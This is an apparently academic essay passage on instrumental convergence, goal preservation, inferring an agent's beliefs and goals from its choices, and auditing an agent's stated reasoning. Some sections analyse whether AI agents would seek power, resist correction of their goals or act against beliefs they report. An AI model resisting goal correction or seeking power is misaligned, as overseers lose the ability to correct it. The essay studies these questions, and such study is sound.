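Gallow tests the thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about her desires. He represents each set of desires she could have as a function that gives a number to every way the world might turn out, or "world" for short. Sia prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. Gallow then assumes that her desires are "sampled randomly", which, apart from a technical condition, means three things:

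- We expect her to value every world equally.
- She is as likely to value a world at any given amount above that average as at the same amount below it.
- Learning how much she values some worlds tells us nothing about how much she values the others.

Gallow accepts this assumption about Sia's desires for the sake of argument, because it seems to follow from the orthogonality thesis if nobody designs those desires. He doesn't claim that real machines would get their desires this way.

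On these assumptions, Gallow proves that in any one-off choice Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, even if one would bring her vast resources and the other is gardening. With three or more acts, some may be more likely than others to be her favourite. But he also assumes here that the description of each world includes what Sia did, so no two acts can lead to the same world. If there are *n* acts, the probability that she chooses any particular one is then at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 per cent for three acts, 12.5 per cent for four and about 0.2 per cent for ten.

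Gallow gets a more definite result by also assuming that the values of all the worlds come from the same normal distribution. An act is then more likely to be Sia's favourite if it leaves less to chance. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world that might result from it, adding up the squares and taking the square root. An act with a certain outcome scores 1, and an act with two equally likely outcomes scores √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. The first act is more likely to come top because the second act's expected utility is an average of two unrelated numbers, and averages are less often extreme. For the same reason, the first act is also more likely to come bottom.

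This bias doesn't obviously favour anything on Bostrom's list. Gallow suggests it might even count against Sia improving her own mind, since she can't predict what she would choose afterwards.

Bostrom's claim is better supported when Sia makes a series of choices. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. If her desires are random in the stronger sense, there is only a one in ten chance that she likes the first prize best, so she will wait with a probability of 0.9. More generally, other things being equal, she is biased towards acts that give her more choices later.

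She is also biased towards keeping her desires, at least in some simple cases. Suppose she will soon choose between *a* and *b*. She knows that if she changes her desires now, she will choose *a*, and that if she keeps them, she can get whichever of the two she prefers. She could end up in three worlds: one where she keeps her desires and gets *a*, one where she keeps them and gets *b*, and one where she changes them and gets *a*. She will change her desires only if she likes the last world best. If the values she assigns to the three worlds come from the same distribution, the probability that she changes her desires is one in three, and the probability that she keeps them is two in three.

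Neither bias implies that Sia will try to survive. Gallow imagines offering her a choice between a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, and playing Russian roulette. Each time she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. He argues that, other things being equal, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to further choices. Her bias against leaving things to chance may conflict with her bias towards more choices. In an online discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given case of seeking power.

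He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

A critic complained online that Gallow's models contained nothing like the acts on Bostrom's list, and that his one-off choices left out the point of convergence, which is to put oneself in a better position for later. Gallow replied that he had proved results about every model and then extended them to series of choices. That seems fair, but his results depend heavily on his third assumption. If someone wants paperclips, we can infer a good deal about how much she values a world with two million of them from how much she values a world with one million. Most goals we can describe have patterns like this, and the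 patterns may explain why factories and money are so widely useful. So Gallow gives us good reason not to infer convergence from ignorance of an agent's goals alone, but convergence could still hold for the goals agents are likely to have.

Philosophers still disagree about how much the thesis can support. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne appeal to it when they argue that AI systems will seek power and self-preservation. Thorstad replies to such arguments that an agent might seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity.

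### Must an agent keep its goal?

Bostrom's list of subgoals includes keeping one's present goals, which is especially relevant to irrational goals because an agent that pursued this subgoal would resist having them corrected. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* presents the usual argument, which concerns an agent that cares only about maximising a certain utility function. The agent will never choose an act that it can foresee would change the function, because it would then stop maximising what it now cares about.

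Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. An agent that abandons a goal will no doubt fail to achieve it, but by then it is no longer the agent's goal. They argue that the agent therefore never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

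In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapted one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button today. She doesn't press it, and the wall remains unfinished. The critic says she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she had to press it to get one.

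The paper answers that means-rationality lets people set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when they fail. The critic replies that Marian's mistake is refusing to take a necessary means to a goal she still has, not the failure itself.

The critic seems to be right about Marian. Broome's version of the instrumental requirement, which *An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out, applies to what a person intends and believes at a single time. Today Marian intends to paint the wall and believes that she won't finish it unless she now intends to press the button, but she doesn't intend to press it. That is incoherent today, whether or not she still has the goal tomorrow. If she instead decides at noon that she no longer cares about the wall, there is no moment at which she has the goal and refuses the means. If the requirement is wide in scope, giving up the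 goal is one way to satisfy it.

Other critics said that a rational agent judges the whole future by its present goal. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day and has ten days left, including today. If it changes its goal tonight to baking cakes, it will make 10 paperclips instead of 100, which is much worse by its present goal. An agent that judged each day by the goal it would have on that day might not mind the change, but one critic pointed out that such an agent would want to give itself very easy goals.

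Southan replied that the argument doesn't assume any particular utility function or predict what agents will do. He accepted that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational, because it makes success more likely, and denied only that instrumental rationality *requires* it. He also allowed that a machine's preferences might lead it to protect its goals, but said this would be because of what those preferences were like, not because of instrumental rationality alone.

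Much of this disagreement is about what a goal is. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and people can cancel an intention without being irrational. If I intend to go to the beach and then lose interest, I haven't failed to take the means to any end I still have. His critics treat a goal as a ranking of possible futures. If an agent assigns more utility to a future with 100 paperclips than to one with 10, choosing the second is irrational under expected utility theory. The timing problem is therefore a good objection to the claim that every rational agent must protect its intentions, but not to the claim that an expected utility maximiser will protect its utilities.

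Either way, it doesn't follow that an irrational goal is worth protecting. The Tuesday man's present preferences may count against taking a pill that would make him mind agony on Tuesdays, because after taking it he would book the operation for Wednesday. Someone who thinks his indifference is irrational will regard this as another bad result of it.

### The madman's savings

The madman who wants a nuclear war needs money, sleep and freedom from arrest. He would need them just as much if he wanted to open a bakery. If a psychiatrist cured him, he could keep his savings and put them to good use. His desire for money could therefore survive the correction of his goal, so we can't dismiss it just because the goal is mad.

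But it doesn't follow that it is good for him to save, because a subgoal that serves almost any goal also serves terrible ones, and for now he is saving for a war. If a bakery is worth having, a transmission principle would support saving for one, but he has no plans to open one. Similarly, accepting the commission was necessary for Professor Procrastinate to write a good review, but he was never going to write it. The madman has some reason to want the money, since he could spend it on something worthwhile, but there is a much stronger reason for him not to have it until someone cures him, since he will spend it on a war.

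## Can an observer tell an agent's goals from its beliefs?

A bank clerk who sees the madman deposit money every month can't tell whether he is saving for a war or a bakery, since people save for all sorts of reasons. Even if she knew what he would choose in every possible situation, she might be unable to separate his goals from his beliefs, because his choices depend on both together.

### Two people who bet on rain

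A friend offers Ann and Ben bets on tomorrow's weather, with chocolates as prizes. Ann's credence in rain is 1/2, but she values a chocolate twice as much if it rains. Ben's credence in rain is 2/3, and he values a chocolate equally in any weather. Suppose a bet pays *r* chocolates if it rains and *d* if it stays dry, and each extra chocolate is worth as much as the last. The expected utility of the bet is then:

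- for Ann: 1/2 × 2*r* + 1/2 × *d* = *r* + *d*/2
- for Ben: 2/3 × *r* + 1/3 × *d* = 2/3 × (*r* + *d*/2)

Ben's figure is always two-thirds of Ann's, so they rank all the bets in the same order. Here are three of them:

| Chocolates if it rains | Chocolates if it stays dry | Expected utility for Ann | Expected utility for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |

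Both want the first bet. If the evidence supports a credence of 1/2 in rain, Ann's belief is sound but her taste is odd, while Ben's taste is ordinary but he is too confident that it will rain, perhaps because he dreamt of a flood.

The difference matters a great deal on Parfit's view. Ben is like the credulous smoker, so his desire for the bet is rational even though his belief is not. Ann may be more like the Tuesday man, if the weather is no better a reason to care more about something than the day of the week is. So an observer who sees only their bets can't apply Parfit's test. But someone who thinks subgoals inherit irrationality from both goals and beliefs can criticise the bet without knowing which is irrational.

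Watching Ann and Ben learn doesn't help an observer if they interpret the evidence in the same way. Suppose they hear a forecast that both consider three times as likely before a dry day as before a rainy one. Ann's credence in rain falls to 1/4 and Ben's to 2/5. The expected utility of a bet is now (2*r* + 3*d*)/4 for Ann and (2*r* + 3*d*)/5 for Ben, so they still agree about every bet.

### The general rule

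There is nothing special about these numbers. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives a general recipe for changing an agent's credences without changing her choices. Pick any positive number γ(*s*) for each state *s*. Multiply the agent's credence in each state by that number, then divide by the total, *T*, so that the new credences add up to 1. Finally, divide all the utilities in each state by the same γ(*s*):

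- Cr′(*s*) = Cr(*s*) × γ(*s*) / *T*
- U′(*x*, *s*) = U(*x*, *s*) / γ(*s*)

When we multiply the new credence by the new utility, γ(*s*) cancels out. Each act's new expected utility is therefore its old expected utility divided by the same number *T*, so the ranking of the acts doesn't change.

To turn Ann into Ben, we use 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather. Ann's credences of 1/2 and 1/2 become 1 and 1/2, which add up to 3/2, so the new credences are 2/3 and 1/3. A chocolate was worth 2 to her in the rain and 1 otherwise, and it is now worth 1 in either case. If we use 99 for rain instead, we get someone who would make the same bets but is 99 per cent sure of rain and hardly cares about chocolates when it rains. We can give Ann any credence in rain between 0 and 1, as long as we adjust her utilities to match.

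*Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that people with the same preferences can still differ, as Ann and Ben do. If we convinced Ben that dreams don't predict the weather, he should become less confident of rain, whereas Ann would have nothing to correct.

### Savage's convention

Savage's argument that an agent's preferences between acts determine her credences holds only if we assume that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state in which she gets it.

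Savage's axioms don't guarantee that a prize has the same utility for an agent in every state. They do require the agent to rank prizes in the same order in every state, which Ann does, since she always prefers more chocolates to fewer. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, says that people often confuse having the same preferences in every state with having the same utilities in every state, which is a stronger condition. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls the stronger condition a "tacit convention" and concludes that the probabilities in Savage's theory may not represent what the agent believes. In his later paper, Karni adds that no choice could refute the convention.

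In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) uses exchange rates to illustrate the problem, following a 1990 paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose that a euro will be worth £1 if the government wins an election and £2 if it loses. A woman is indifferent between a bet that pays £200 if the government wins and one that pays £200 if it loses. If a pound is worth the same to her whoever wins, her credence in a loss is 1/2. But in euros, the first bet pays €200 and the second pays €100. If a *euro* is worth the same to her whoever wins, she must think a loss twice as likely as a win, so her credence in a loss is 2/3.

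Finding out what pounds and euros will buy after the election could settle this only if we also assumed something about what she wants to buy.

The convention is often harmless, since most people would value £10 about equally whichever horse won a race, but it is much less plausible when the agent cares about the state itself. In an example that Tsakas adapts from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann, a man is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. His wife values money more if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays out $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she would lose $10,000 if he recovered and gain $90,000 if he didn't.

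If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her credence that he will recover is 0.9. If it is worth twice as much when he recovers, her credence is 9/11, or about 0.82. If it is worth three times as much, her credence is 0.75. An observer who used the convention would think she was more hopeful than she was. Savage admitted to Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

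### Ramsey's coin and Davidson's charity

In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey tried to derive both credences and utilities from preferences. Elliott explains that an ordinary ranking shows the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. Ramsey saw that gambles could reveal their strength, but to use gambles he needed to know at least one of the person's credences.

Ramsey therefore looked for an event that the agent didn't care about in itself, which he called "ethically neutral". Suppose a woman prefers swimming to running and doesn't care how a coin lands. If she is indifferent between a gamble that gives her swimming on heads and running on tails and one that gives her the reverse, her credence in heads must be 1/2. If she is also indifferent between either gamble and cycling, cycling must be halfway between swimming and running in value. By finding more halfway points,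 he could build a scale for her desires and use it to work out her other credences from the bets she would accept.

The difficulty is how to tell that an event is neutral. Baccelli reports that some of Ramsey's followers, including Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes in 1956, defined neutrality by the agent's indifference to swapping the prizes. But suppose Cara has a credence of 1/3 in rain and values chocolates twice as much if it rains. The expected utility of a bet is then:

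1/3 × 2*r* + 2/3 × *d* = 2/3 × (*r* + *d*)

She doesn't mind if we swap *r* and *d*, so rain passes the test even though her credence in it isn't 1/2. Ramsey's own definition instead required that the agent not care whether the event happens. Baccelli thinks that on either definition, assuming a neutral event exists largely assumes the problem away.

This seems a little harsh for a coin toss, since few people care how a coin lands. Extending the method from the coin to the weather is harder. To find Ann's credence in rain, Ramsey would need to know how much she values chocolates in the rain. He could compare how much she values "rain and a chocolate" and "dry weather and a chocolate" by making each the prize in a coin toss, but nobody can arrange the weather, so Ann would have to imagine the choice. Tsakas points out that many later solutions also rely on hypothetical choices. For example,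 Schervish and his colleagues let the agent compare lotteries in different states.

In his later work on how to interpret a speaker whose language we don't know, Davidson combined Ramsey's approach with a principle of charity, on which we should assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by our own standards. This principle doesn't settle the case of Ann and Ben, though it is often sensible and it is hard to see how interpretation could begin without some such assumption. If we are charitable about the bettor's beliefs, we will conclude that her credence in rain is 1/2 and that she has an odd taste in chocolates, but if we are charitable about her tastes, we will conclude that she is too confident of rain. If we always assume that people's beliefs are sound, we will blame their goals for every strange subgoal.

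### When the agent may be irrational

So far we have assumed that the agent maximises expected utility. Without that assumption, it is even harder to infer credences from bets. The philosopher Alexander Pruss imagines Bob, who values a bet that pays a dollar on heads at 60 cents, but one that pays a yen on heads at only 0.30 yen. We would infer a credence in heads of 0.6 from the first bet and 0.3 from the second. Pruss thinks that people can have credences no matter how irrationally they act, so Bob's bets may be a poor guide to his credences. A reader replied that if someone's irrationality followed a simple pattern, we could still infer their credences from suitable test bets, though no method would work for every pattern.

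Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They model a person as a reward function, *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner, *p*, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer knows what she would do in every situation and wants to find the *p* and *R* that produce this behaviour.

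Any reward function can fit an agent's observed behaviour, because we can always combine it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour anyway. For example, a woman who campaigns to keep her village library open might want it to close but be extremely bad at getting what she wants.

We can also reverse both parts at once. Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. She may value tea at 1 and coffee at 0 and choose whichever she values more. Or she may value tea at −1 and coffee at 0 and choose whichever she values *less*. In general, if −*p* is the planner that treats every reward function as *p* would treat its negative, then:

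(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

A fully rational agent with one set of goals behaves exactly like a fully anti-rational agent with the opposite goals. More observation won't help the observer tell them apart, because the observer already knows everything the agent would do.

Simplicity gives us almost no reason to prefer the first explanation to the second. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function makes the program only slightly longer.

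Some implausible explanations of a person's behaviour are also among the simplest. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of it. The explanation that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way is hardly any longer than that description.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible explanation, on which people have familiar goals and make particular mistakes, is more complicated than these silly ones, partly because it would have to specify every bias in detail. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the conclusion that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a set of goals from its opposite doesn't depend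 on it.

The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stood for the true explanation, which would make that explanation the simplest. But they would already have to know which explanation was true to design the language.

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that we share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, if someone runs out of a burning house, we assume that he doesn't want to burn. These assumptions are usually good, but we can't derive them from behaviour alone. So anyone who calls a subgoal irrational because of the goal or belief behind it has already relied on such assumptions to identify that goal or belief.

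### The robot that turns on the radio

It sometimes helps to look at how an agent reaches its decisions. In a poker example from an appendix to the same paper, Alice has a very strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. Her goal and her belief are both reversed in the second case, so she calls either way.

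If Alice were a computer program, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called when those chances were high or low. But we would need to know that a variable called something like "probability of winning" really represented that probability. For a human Alice, we would have to find out which processes in her brain represented what.

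In another example of Armstrong's, a robot has to put block A into storage. Block B is in the way, so one part of the robot's program has the job of gripping B. Before it grips B, the robot turns on some music. Either of two programs could explain this:

- The robot's only goal at this stage is to grip B, and its list of plans includes turning on the radio as a way to do that. It tries the radio first, finds that it hasn't gripped B, and then grips B in the ordinary way.
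- The robot has the goals of gripping B and reaching a state labelled "enjoyment". Its list of plans includes turning on the radio as a way to reach enjoyment.

With the first program, turning on the radio is a subgoal that rests on a false means-end belief. With the second, it is an effective means to a goal that the rest of the robot doesn't share. The difference is like the one between Ben and Ann, except that here we can look inside. (The label "enjoyment" doesn't prove that the robot enjoys anything, of course.)

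Even if we find the first program, we can't conclude that the subgoal rests on an *irrational* belief. Perhaps the radio's vibrations once shook B loose, and the robot had reason to think they would do so again. We would need to know how the robot acquired the belief, and the program may not record that.

We may also have to look at more than one part of the robot. Suppose the part that makes plans produces a single plan, "turn on the radio and grip B". This plan works, but turning on the radio seems unnecessary. The plan is inefficient if the goal of a higher part of the program is to use as few steps as possible, but it is good if that goal includes having the radio on, even if the part that made the plan has no information about why.

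Armstrong thinks there may sometimes be no single answer about what the whole system's goals are. He compares the second program to a person who follows a manager's instructions but has preferences of his own. If a warehouse worker puts on music before he moves a box, the warehouse isn't making a mistake about how to move boxes. But if a supervising part of the robot deleted the enjoyment goal whenever it found it, that would be a good reason to say the robot's real goal was to put A into storage.

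### What else an observer can assume

An observer who can't see an agent's inner workings needs some other assumption. If she assumes the agent acts optimally, she can learn its reward function, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit, by watching it in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this result to Amin and Singh. They also cite work in which Evans and colleagues infer people's preferences along with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. Both methods require the observer to know roughly how the agent goes wrong, if it does.

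The economist Jacques Drèze suggested in 1961 that we could separate credences from utilities by looking at agents who can influence which state comes about. Suppose Ann and Ben will each get a box of chocolates whatever the weather, and can press a button that makes rain more likely. If neither cares about the weather for any other reason, Ann will press it because she values chocolates more in the rain, and Ben, who doesn't, won't bother. Karni developed a theory based on a similar idea, in which people can take actions that affect what happens and receive information before they choose. For example, someone might change her diet and buy health insurance after a blood test.

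Baccelli argues that such influence isn't always necessary. If an agent has several sets of credences and judges each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it, her choices can sometimes reveal what those sets are. But he assumes that utility depends on the state in the same way for every act. His argument also doesn't help with agents like Ann and Ben, who maximise expected utility with a single set of credences.

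Tsakas has a different solution, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the paralysed man takes part in a trial of a new drug. His wife knows that he had a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but not which he got. She cares whether he recovers, but once that is fixed, she doesn't care which he was given.

We can therefore offer her bets on the drug that pay only if he recovers, and others that pay only if he doesn't. Suppose that, for the case where he recovers, she is indifferent between $300 if he had the drug and $400 if he had the placebo. Her credence that he had the drug, given that he recovers, must be 4/7. It doesn't matter how much she values money when he is well, because both prizes are for that case. Suppose similar bets show that her credence that he had the drug, given that he *doesn't* recover, is 1/3. If *x* is her credence that he will recover, then:

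4/7 × *x* + 1/3 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2

This gives *x* = 0.7. Her credence in his recovery, given that he had the placebo, is therefore (3/7 × 0.7) / 0.5 = 0.6. This is also the credence she would have had in his recovery if there had been no trial.

The method still requires an assumption about what she wants, but it is easier to believe that she doesn't care which pill he took than that she doesn't care whether he recovers. The assumption would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects. The method would also fail if she thought the drug made no difference, because both of her conditional credences would then be 1/2 and any value of *x* would solve the equation.

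*Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which compares people with ChatGPT, assumes that we know the reward for a correct answer and tries to recover beliefs from choices between two answers. If someone always picks the answer she thinks more likely, her choice of A shows only that her credence in A is at least 1/2. But if her choices are noisy and she slips more often when the options seem nearly equal, we can learn more from how often she chooses A. For example, at a given level of noise, she might choose A 73 per cent of the time if her credence in it is 0.6 and 95 per cent of the time if it is 0.8. The paper shows that this kind of noise makes it possible to identify her beliefs, provided there isn't a second kind as well. Even then, it can be hard in practice to tell noisy choices based on correct beliefs from choices based on mistaken ones.

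How much an observer can infer also depends on which comparisons the agent makes. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies agents who care about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. It finds that comparisons within a single state identify neither the agents' probabilities nor their utilities, but comparisons across states reveal more.

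Even when an observer could separate beliefs from utilities in principle, she may not have enough data to do it. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) applies a statistical model to the choices of a large language model. Choices under uncertainty could reveal the options' expected utilities quite precisely but gave little information about the beliefs and utilities behind them, because a change in beliefs could almost compensate for a change in utilities. Fixing the zero and unit of the utility scale didn't help. The paper presents this as a feature of its results and doesn't claim to prove that separation is impossible.

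One way to learn what an agent believes is to ask it. The decision theorist Robert Nau thinks that true probabilities make sense only as something we take for granted and learn about from what people tell us. But the agent may not act on the beliefs it reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test for language models. If a model acts on the belief it reports, then once we know that belief, the rest of the context should not help us predict its choice. Suppose it reports a credence of 1/2 in rain in two conversations but recommends an umbrella far more often in one of them. Either it isn't acting on the credence it reports, or something else about the context affects its choice. Risk aversion can't explain the difference if it is the same in both conversations. But if one user had mentioned an expensive suit, the model might reasonably care more about keeping that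 user dry, so the test works only if the context doesn't change what the model is trying to achieve.

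## What can an audit show when the premises cannot be checked separately?

Suppose an agent reports its reasoning: a goal, a few beliefs and the subgoal it derived from them. A reviewer has to decide whether to let the agent go ahead. She may be unable to check the goal and the beliefs separately, but she can still audit the derivation.

### Three findings an auditor might report

She might find that the step follows from the stated premises, that the premises are sound, or that the subgoal is acceptable, meaning that it would be a good idea to pursue it given everything she knows. Some earlier cases show how these findings come apart:

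| Case | Does the step follow? | Are the premises sound? | Is the subgoal acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credulous smoker decides to smoke | yes | no | no |
| The traveller with two false beliefs sets out at 8.50 | yes | no | yes |
| Kenny bakes a giant loaf and forgets the cake | yes | yes | no |
| A woman who knows she needs the 8.10 sets out for the 8.40 | no | yes | no |

An auditor can check the smoker's step without checking his premises, just as an accountant can confirm that forty invoices add up to £4,210 without knowing whether any of them is genuine. The auditor supposes that smoking protects health and asks whether someone who wanted to be healthy would then have a reason to smoke. She can do this even when she can't tell whether the goal or the belief is the odd one, as with Ann's and Ben's bets on rain.

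An auditor commits herself to very little when she finds that a step follows. She can agree that murder follows from the ruler's ambition and his belief without recommending murder.

The finding also depends on which premises the agent stated. A subgoal that makes sense given some goals and beliefs can stop making sense when others are added, whereas a valid conclusion still follows however many premises are added. The giant loaf is a sensible way for Kenny to get a loaf until we add that he also wants a cake and is short of flour. An auditor who approves a step should therefore ask which goals and beliefs the agent left out.

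### Recording what depends on what

A truth maintenance system is a program that keeps track of why another program reached its conclusions. Jon Doyle described one in 1979, and *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains how it works before proposing a different design.

Doyle's program stores each inference as a justification, which links a conclusion to the statements that support it. A justification can also require that certain statements *not* be among the program's current beliefs. Kenny could have used this kind of justification: bake the giant loaf because the display needs one, unless something else needs the flour. That justification would no longer hold once he remembered the cake.

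The program accepts a conclusion if at least one of its justifications holds, but it doesn't allow circular justifications. Suppose a man wants to catch a train because he has bought a ticket, and he bought the ticket because he wanted to catch the train. Neither supports the other unless he has another reason to travel.

De Kleer's design also records, for each conclusion, the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. He calls this collection of sets the conclusion's label.

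Take the woman who wants to save her library, on the evening before the meeting. She also has a dog that needs a pill early in the morning. Leaving out the obvious ones, her assumptions are:

- L: the library is worth saving
- M: the council meets tomorrow morning
- T: only the 8.10 would get her there in time
- D: the dog's health is worth protecting
- P: the dog needs its pill at 6.45

The record then grows one step at a time:

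1. She derives attending the meeting from L and M, so its label is {L, M}.
2. She derives catching the 8.10 from attending the meeting and T, so its label is {L, M, T}.
3. She derives setting her alarm for 6.30 from catching the train, so its label is also {L, M, T}.
4. She derives giving the dog its pill at 6.45 from D and P, so its label is {D, P}.
5. She derives setting the same alarm from giving the pill, so the alarm's label now contains two sets, {L, M, T} and {D, P}.

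Now a friend phones to say that the council has cancelled the meeting. She withdraws M, which leaves L, T, D and P. A subgoal still has support if the remaining assumptions include every member of at least one set in its label. The train's only set is {L, M, T}, which contains M, so she should give the train up. The alarm still has {D, P}, so she should keep it.

If the vet then tells her the pill can wait until lunchtime, she also withdraws P, and the alarm has no support left. If the council reinstates the meeting, she can restore M, and the train and the alarm regain their support without any new reasoning. In Khan and Lespérance's model, where a subgoal can have only one parent, an alarm stored under the train would have disappeared with it.

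The two sets behind the alarm have no members in common, so no single mistake can undermine both. Suppose her second reason for getting up early were a dental appointment in the same city, which she could reach only by the same train. The sets would then share the assumption that the 8.10 will get her to the city in time. She would still have two reasons for setting the alarm, but if that assumption were wrong, both reasons would fail. An auditor should therefore check how much the sets overlap as well as how many there are.

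None of this tests whether the assumptions are any good. De Kleer's system treats each statement as a bare symbol and accepts justifications from the program that does the reasoning without checking them. A belief that a woman based on her horoscope could have an equally tidy label. The label would help an auditor find the horoscope, but the auditor would still have to decide what to think of it.

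The record also covers only the inferences the agent has made. The man who bought a smoke alarm because of his horoscope ignored the fire brigade's leaflet, so the leaflet wouldn't appear in his label. The auditor would have to add the leaflet herself to find out whether his subgoal is robust.

### When a bad result counts against several premises at once

Dependency records are also useful when assumptions conflict. If several assumptions together lead to a contradiction, de Kleer's system stores them as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't all be true. He describes an earlier program, LOCAL, that looked for faults in electronic circuits. It assumed that every component was working and predicted the measurements. If a prediction was wrong, at least one of the components it depended on had to be faulty, but the wrong prediction didn't show which.

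The French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed the same difficulty in testing scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes his conclusion that when a prediction fails, at least one of the hypotheses used to make it is unacceptable, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed."

One of Duhem's examples is Foucault's experiment on light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that light would travel faster in water than in air, and physicists took the experiment to show the reverse. But the prediction also relied on assumptions about how water and air act on the particles. Duhem thought physicists could have changed those assumptions and still held that light consists of particles, if they had considered it worth the effort.

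Blaming the background assumptions is sometimes a mistake, though. When Uranus didn't move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to discover Neptune. When Mercury didn't move as predicted either, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to everything we believe. He held that a person could keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of her other beliefs. Philosophers now use the name "Duhem–Quine problem" for the difficulty of telling which belief is at fault.

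If a sound goal and a sound belief always led to a good subgoal, a bad subgoal would show that at least one of them was unsound, but not which. Someone attached to either one could blame the other. *Duhem's problem revisited* (2020) argues that logic alone can't settle such questions, and that every philosopher or scientist who has settled one has relied on further information about where the fault was likely to be.

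### Dividing the blame

An auditor can get that information from probabilities. Suppose that before seeing the subgoal, she thinks the goal is sound with probability 0.9 and the belief with probability 0.6, and that the two are independent. She thinks the chance of a bad subgoal is 0.1 if both are sound, since even sensible people are sometimes unlucky or careless, and 0.8 otherwise. She then finds that the subgoal is bad.

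| Goal | Belief | Probability before | Chance of a bad subgoal | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | 0.54 | 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.13 |
| sound | unsound | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.288 | 0.68 |
| unsound | sound | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.11 |
| unsound | unsound | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.422, the probability she had assigned to a bad subgoal. Dividing each product by 0.422 gives the last column. The probability that the goal is sound has fallen slightly, to 0.13 + 0.68 = 0.81, and the probability that the belief is sound has fallen by more than half, to 0.13 + 0.11 = 0.24.

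In this example, the difference comes entirely from the starting probabilities. If we swap them, so that the goal starts at 0.6 and the belief at 0.9, the results swap too, and the goal ends at 0.24. If both start at 0.75, both end at about 0.51. The auditor might reasonably worry that the results only reflect her own prejudices.

An auditor may be able to tell which premise is at fault if some feature of the bad subgoal points to one of them. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) explains why with an example from astronomy. Laplace's calculations seemed to show that Newton's theory explained why the moon was gradually speeding up. Adams later found a mistake in the calculations, and the theory no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

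Dorling also starts with a probability of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the assumption. On his figures, the theory falls only to about 0.897, while the assumption falls to about 0.003. When he swaps the starting probabilities, the assumption still falls much further, from 0.9 to 0.067, while the theory falls only from 0.6 to 0.56.

This is because nearly all serious rivals to Newton's theory had the same trouble with the moon, so replacing the theory wouldn't have helped. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall. Many rival theories predicted that they would rise, so when they did, the rise counted heavily against Marx's theory.

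The same thing can happen with subgoals. The woman might be standing on an empty platform at ten past eight, waiting for a train that doesn't run today. She would be no more likely to be there if her library weren't worth saving. So we can set the chance of this mistake at 0.1 if her belief about the train is sound and 0.8 if it isn't, whether or not her goal is sound. Even if the probability that her goal is sound starts at only 0.6 and the probability that her belief is sound starts at 0.9, the first stays at 0.6 while the second falls to 0.53.

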